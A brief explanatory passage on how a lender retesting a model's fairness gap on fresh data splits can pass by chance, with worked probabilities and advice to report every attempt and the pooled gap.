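A lender that keeps testing on fresh data until it passes can still pass by chance. If the true gap is 0.07, a new test split of the original size has about a 31% chance of showing a gap within 0.05. Over three such splits, the chance of at least one pass is about 68%. The lender should report every attempt. If the thresholds haven't changed between attempts, it should also report the gap for all the test splits combined.
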